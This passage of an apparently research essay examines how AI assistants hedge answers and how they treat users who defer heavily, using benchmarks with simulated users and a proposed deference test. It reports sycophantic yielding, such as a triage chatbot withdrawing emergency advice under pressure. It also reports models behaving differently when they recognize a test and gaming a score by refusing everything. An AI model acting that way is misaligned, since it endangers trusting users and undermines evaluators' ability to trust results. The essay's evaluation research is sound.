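### Fulfilling the duty or shifting the blame

A provider could argue that a clear hedge is all it owes B, because it has been honest about the answer's limits and an adult can decide whether to check. The court in *Montgomery* also treated patients as capable of accepting risks they had been told about.

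The objection is that a hedge can shift the blame to the user without reducing the danger. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". In one of Denecke and Gabarron's invented replies, the chatbot says that heartburn is "never dangerous" and that the user should ignore it, then adds that its advice is no substitute for a professional opinion, which contradicts the advice without correcting it. Almost 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after reading this reply, but most had recognized that the advice was wrong, so the disclaimer may explain little of that result.

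Whether a hedge is reasonable depends largely on who is better placed to check. Any drug database lists the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, and a provider can easily look it up. If the provider leaves that to B, B is less likely to do it and may do it badly. C's case is different because only C knew about the warfarin. "This assumes you take no other medicines" prompts C to supply a fact that the provider could not have found in a database. A hedge is also reasonable when nobody could settle the question without an examination, as with the pain in the calf.

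Under Posner's test, a provider can't count its disclaimer as much of a precaution if its own data show that people like B skip it. B would still have less to complain about if the hedge had named a check that took one minute.

### When every answer has a hedge

Users have good reason to stop reading a hedge that appears on every answer, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that moving a disclaimer or making it bold did not significantly change how much they said it influenced them. Some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so it did not track whether people stopped reading disclaimers they saw repeatedly.

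Some evidence also favors persistent disclaimers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three measures and found that a persistent disclaimer did the most to help people rely on AI when they should, but only in one of two tasks, logic problems from a law school admission test. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, interprets the same experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. The mixed result gives some support to both interpretations.

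Strong hedges on every answer would be much worse than a mild disclaimer. In the earlier invented example, an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, acting on a right answer is worth $1,000, and acting on a wrong one costs $10,000. B acts on 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so an answer is worth $502.50 to B on average. Suppose every answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and B, like the people in *Relying on the Unreliable*, relied on only 4% of them, whether right or wrong. The average value would then be $18, a $38 gain from right answers minus a $20 loss from wrong ones. B might recover some of the difference by looking elsewhere, but the assistant would have hidden the fact that it is usually right.

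### Precautions that don't depend on B reading a warning

A database check can correct an answer before B sees it, so it works even if B reads only the first word. Other measures make the user do something first, such as commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call these interventions "cognitive forcing". *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions they reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. However, three of them failed in a study where 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who least enjoyed effortful thinking.

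*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective measures frustrating. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, answering before seeing the AI's prediction did not significantly change final accuracy.

B had no view about ibuprofen, so asking for one would probably have produced a guess. The assistant would do better to ask what other medicines the user takes and wait for the reply before answering. The reply would have supplied the fact that C left out. Models may need training to ask such questions. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%, although vague instructions led to many mistakes.

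### Should hedging vary with deference?

An assistant's stated confidence should depend only on how likely the answer is to be right. If it told user A "that's correct" and user B "I'm not sure" about the same fact, it would mislead at least one of them. If the answer was right, user B would also be less likely to benefit from it.

An assistant should also consider how much harm a mistake could do when deciding whether to suggest a check. A 5% chance of error hardly matters in an answer about a film's release date, but it is worth mentioning in an answer about a drug dose. Models may do the opposite. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

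Deference could reasonably affect how the assistant presents a doubt. If B writes "great, taking two now", the assistant could start its next message by repeating the doubt and naming one thing to check. A would get the same information, perhaps at the end of a paragraph. If the assistant misjudged how deferential someone was, the harm would be a slightly blunt sentence.

Better hedging also gives users more reason to trust the answers that have no hedge. In the sorted example, 3 of the 60 confident answers were wrong. A might still mention one of these to a pharmacist, but B would have more reason than before to act on it at once, because B has learned that the assistant says when it is unsure. A provider that relies on hedging to protect people like B must therefore be especially careful with confident answers where a mistake would be dangerous.

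## Testing assistants on users who defer heavily

To protect people like B, a provider has to know how often its assistant gives wrong answers and which users get them. The average score across all users can improve while answers get worse for those who defer most.

### How a better average can hide more harm

Suppose 10% of users are deferential and act on 80% of the wrong answers they receive, while everyone else acts on 20%. Model X is wrong 4% of the time with all users. Model Y is wrong 8% of the time with deferential users and 2.5% of the time with other users. The table shows what happens when each model answers 10,000 questions.

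| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 (4%) | 305 (3.05%) |
| Acted on by deferential users | 32 | 64 |
| Acted on by everyone else | 72 | 45 |
| Total acted on | 104 (1.04%) | 109 (1.09%) |

Model Y makes about a quarter fewer mistakes, so a test that reported only the average would favor it. But users act on slightly more of its mistakes, because it makes more of them with the people most likely to believe it.

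Counting only the mistakes that people act on still hides most of the problem, because the totals for X and Y are nearly equal even though deferential users act on twice as many wrong answers with Y. The totals also depend on the share of users who are deferential. If that share were below about 8.6%, Y would have the lower total, but each deferential user would be as badly off as before.

Counting right answers doesn't help Y either. In earlier examples, acting on a right answer was worth $1,000 and acting on a wrong one cost $10,000. Deferential users in those examples acted on 95% of right answers, while others acted on 50%. With those figures, the average answer is worth $419 from X and $417 from Y, but for deferential users it is worth $592 from X and $234 from Y.

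The evidence that real models resemble Y is indirect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models were less accurate for users with little education. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and by 8.9 points when the user mentioned an emotional state. Neither study measured deference, but errors could last longer in conversations with deferential users, because a user who never questions an answer never prompts the model to correct it.

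### When the same answer is less safe for some users

The same answer from a model may be more dangerous for some users than for others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. They recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile covered 14 factors. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

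Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered the questions without access to the profiles. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, o3 rated the answers about 5, or "safe". When told that the user was highly vulnerable, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed at 5 or rose toward 6.

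The researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact size of the drop. After reading about someone's illness and debts, o3 might rate almost any advice lower. Still, the ratings fell for highly vulnerable users with all three models and in both subjects.

Real users often mention some of their circumstances, which might let a model adjust its advice. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge without the profile.

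The facts professionals considered most relevant helped no more than the facts ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped, so the remaining gap doesn't seem to come from users mentioning the wrong things. A more likely reason is that five facts can't convey how 14 facts combine. The models may also have made poor use of what they learned, or there may have been no very safe advice to give. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

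The profiles varied how vulnerable users were, but not how much they deferred. Researchers could adapt the method to deference by telling the judge what the user will do next. For example, the judge should rate an answer that omits the risk of bleeding as more dangerous when told that B will take the tablets within a minute.

### Simulated users who want the assistant to decide

Some tests come closer to measuring how assistants treat deference by having an AI model play the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025 on six behaviors. In its "Defer Important Decisions" test, the simulated user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, says they will act on the answer, and gives a reason for not deciding themselves, such as stress. Here "defer" means that the assistant hands the decision back, so assistants that resist the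 user's deference score high.

The average score was 39%. The assistant typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Even within one company, scores ranged from 2% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 49% for o3.

The judge was also o3, so it scored its own answers, but three other AI judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the workers' average rating was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between individual workers and the average of the others.

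The test measures whether the assistant decides for the user, not how good the decision is. This measure suits the daughter's question about the care home better than B's question about ibuprofen, where an assistant reluctant to decide would be no help. Each test is also a single message, so it can't show whether an assistant gives in gradually over several messages.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models in conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who presses the assistant at planned points, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether a particular good or bad behavior occurred. On criteria about users' agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behavior in 56% of conversations and avoided the harmful one in 44%. These are stress tests, so the figures don't estimate how often such behavior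 occurs in ordinary use.

In one conversation, the simulated user was choosing between a secure but stagnant job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested ways to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it said, "Turn down this offer." The user challenged this, and the model admitted it had been too certain. A user like B would not have challenged it, and might already have written to the employer to decline.

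Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and the AI judge's verdict matched the majority's in 83% of cases. That may be about as much agreement as one can expect, because pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time on four criteria that several experts rated.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tests whether assistants give in to pressure. An AI model plays a user who repeats requests or pushes back over five messages, adapting to each reply. Another model scores the whole conversation before identifying which rules the assistant broke, so that a long list of small faults can't inflate the score. The simulated user behaves almost the opposite way to B. An assistant can pass by refusing to change its position, which helps B only if the position was right.

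An assistant that gives in to pressure can still harm users who seem deferential in other ways. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients talking to medical triage chatbots. In one exchange, a chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, but withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information. An assistant that yields this easily endangers users who want to be told that everything is fine and then believe it.

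Other tests vary traits related to deference. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 16-turn conversations with 30 vulnerable personas and varies their distress and delusional beliefs. An AI judge scores each turn, and human annotators checked a subset of its scores. *Ask or Answer* (2026) varies how much simulated users know about health and how committed they are to their beliefs. Human evaluators checked that these users kept to their assigned profiles throughout the conversation. A test of deference would need a similar check, since a simulated user who starts out trusting might become skeptical halfway through.

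### A test that isolates deference

None of these tests compares a user who defers with an otherwise identical user who checks. A test could do so with three simulated users who differ only in how they respond to answers. They would have the same age, education, illness and writing style, ask the same questions, and reveal the same facts at the same points.

| Simulated user | Typical response to an answer |
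|---|---|
| Checks | "Thanks, I'll ask my pharmacist about that." |
| Accepts quietly | "Thanks." |
| Announces deference | "You know better than me. I'll do what you say." |

The quiet user is important because this user gives the assistant no sign of deference. If the assistant made more mistakes with this user than with the one who checks, it would be less careful when it didn't expect anyone to check its answers. If it made more mistakes only with the user who announces deference, it would be reacting to the announcement. The user who checks should report what the pharmacist said only after the scored answer, because reporting it earlier would give the assistant information it lacked in the other conversations.

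The conversations should be long, perhaps 40 messages, with the same risky question near the beginning in some and near the end in others. A six-turn test would probably miss a gradual change like the one Winters alleges. Some questions should have answers that are safe to follow, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Pharmacists could write the answer key for questions about drugs. Scorers should first rate the safety of the assistant's answer seeing only the answer, so that knowing which user received it can't influence them. They could then rate its safety again after seeing the user's profile and likely next action, as in *Safe for Whom?*.

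Smaller differences take more conversations to detect. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 250 independent conversations with each kind of user to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as model Y's, 2.5% versus 8%. To detect a gap of 4% versus 5%, it would need about 6,700 with each kind. Few researchers could recruit that many people for 40-message conversations, so simulation is attractive despite its faults.

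Researchers should report errors and refusals for each kind of user, and present the results for the worst-served group as prominently as the average. They should choose the groups in advance. With ten groups of 250 users and a true error rate of 4% in every group, the worst group would typically show an error rate of about 6% by chance.

Whether a result is good depends on what the provider owes users. Model X meets a single standard of accuracy because it is wrong equally often with everyone. But deferential users would act on a wrong answer on 3.2% of their questions, compared with 0.8% for other users. To bring deferential users down to 0.8%, X would have to be wrong with them only 1% of the time. Because an assistant often can't tell which users are deferential, a provider would probably have to reach that 1% error rate for everyone.

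### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares users' real replies in ChatGPT conversations with replies that AI models wrote in their place. When the assistant had agreed with a claim that an AI judge considered wrong, real users who replied pushed back 12% of the time, while the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, did so 58% of the time. In one conversation, the assistant had agreed with a user who argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user refuted the claim it was supposed to hold.

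That is a serious fault in a test of deference, because a simulated user who knows the right answer may correct a mistake that B would have accepted. When Huang told the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew, it still disputed 41% of these mistaken agreements. But another simulator, Claude Haiku 4.5, pushed back slightly less often overall than real users did, in a smaller sample.

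Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with 50 people who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the answer began confidently, people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the topic. The most accurate simulator, Mistral Small, relied on it 33% to 53% of the time. Another, Phi 3.5 Mini, relied on most answers that began by expressing doubt, which people rarely did. Wang and Hu did not test any of the most advanced models, which might do better.

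But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, found that a more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic user. In its tasks, the simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another. Simulators may also be least realistic for the people a test most needs to represent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

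These problems matter less if researchers use simulation only to measure how often the assistant is wrong with each kind of user. They can script the simulated users' responses, so that the deferential user always accepts the answer, and use experiments with human participants to measure what share of the errors people act on. In the example of models X and Y, simulation could supply the error rates of 2.5% and 8%, but the 20% and 80% shares would have to come from experiments with people.

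A script can't remove every unwanted difference between the users. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users who start with the same description can develop different traits during an experiment. If one health coach talks technically to a simulated "30-year-old man" and another talks to him in general terms, the model may portray the first coach's user as a serious athlete. Similarly, an instruction to defer might make a simulated user sound less educated or more anxious. The test would then mix the effect of deference with effects like those Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

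Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated users about traits that the experiment shouldn't affect. If the deferential users report less schooling than the others, the comparison isn't fair. Specifying such traits in advance can reduce the problem, but it does so reliably only if the traits are relevant to the experiment. Leaving them out can change the conclusion. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a simulation in which the preferred version of a client contract changed when the researchers removed the descriptions of the simulated users, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

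### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than usual, or may misbehave because the test appears to require it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out either possibility. They tried to make their users less obviously simulated by varying capitalization and punctuation and by scanning the conversations for leaked instructions.

An assistant may be more cautious when it suspects a test. Comparing kinds of user partly corrects for this, because caution applied equally to all of them would not change the difference between them. But the assistant might be most cautious with the users who seem most deferential, since "You know better than me, I'll do what you say" sounds more like a test than "Thanks". Researchers could check for this by asking the model, in separate trials, which conversations it thinks are tests. They could also continue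 real conversations donated by users, changing only the last few messages.

### Studying real users

Studying real conversations avoids many of these problems, but transcripts rarely show what people do next, as Biswas and Lin acknowledge. The experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) records which web pages participants visit while they use a chatbot, which shows whether they checked an answer and whether they used a website or just another AI. A similar study could ask people a week later what they had done.

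To measure how often people act on errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues planted the errors themselves, with approval from an ethics board, and used harmless tasks such as planning a trip. Studies with medical questions would be safer if participants advised an imaginary patient and researchers corrected every planted error before the participants left. The corrections are needed because deferential participants are the most likely to remember a false answer and use it later.

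Finding these participants is difficult because the authority projection scale that Sharma and colleagues used would miss someone like B. A short experiment with planted errors would find quieter users because it measures whether they accept the errors. The researchers could then invite the most deferential tenth to share their conversations for a few months. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a comparable study of emotional over-reliance, which used categories tested against human judgment to classify people's chat histories over many sessions.

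Someone who does whatever an assistant suggests might join a study because the assistant suggested it, so a person should ask for consent outside the chat, and ask again after a few days. Participants should be able to remove conversations, including those that mention other people, before anyone reads them. The researchers could keep the ratings and delete the text to limit what a leak could reveal.

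People who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't, and Kempermann and colleagues note that donated conversations cover only some kinds of users. They also point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. In 2025 they argued that ChatGPT was increasingly likely to come under those rules. Such access could include people who would never join a study, but most of them would not have agreed to let a stranger examine how readily they defer. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by having the provider run the analysis on its own systems and release only totals for large groups, though they would then need a way to check the provider's work.
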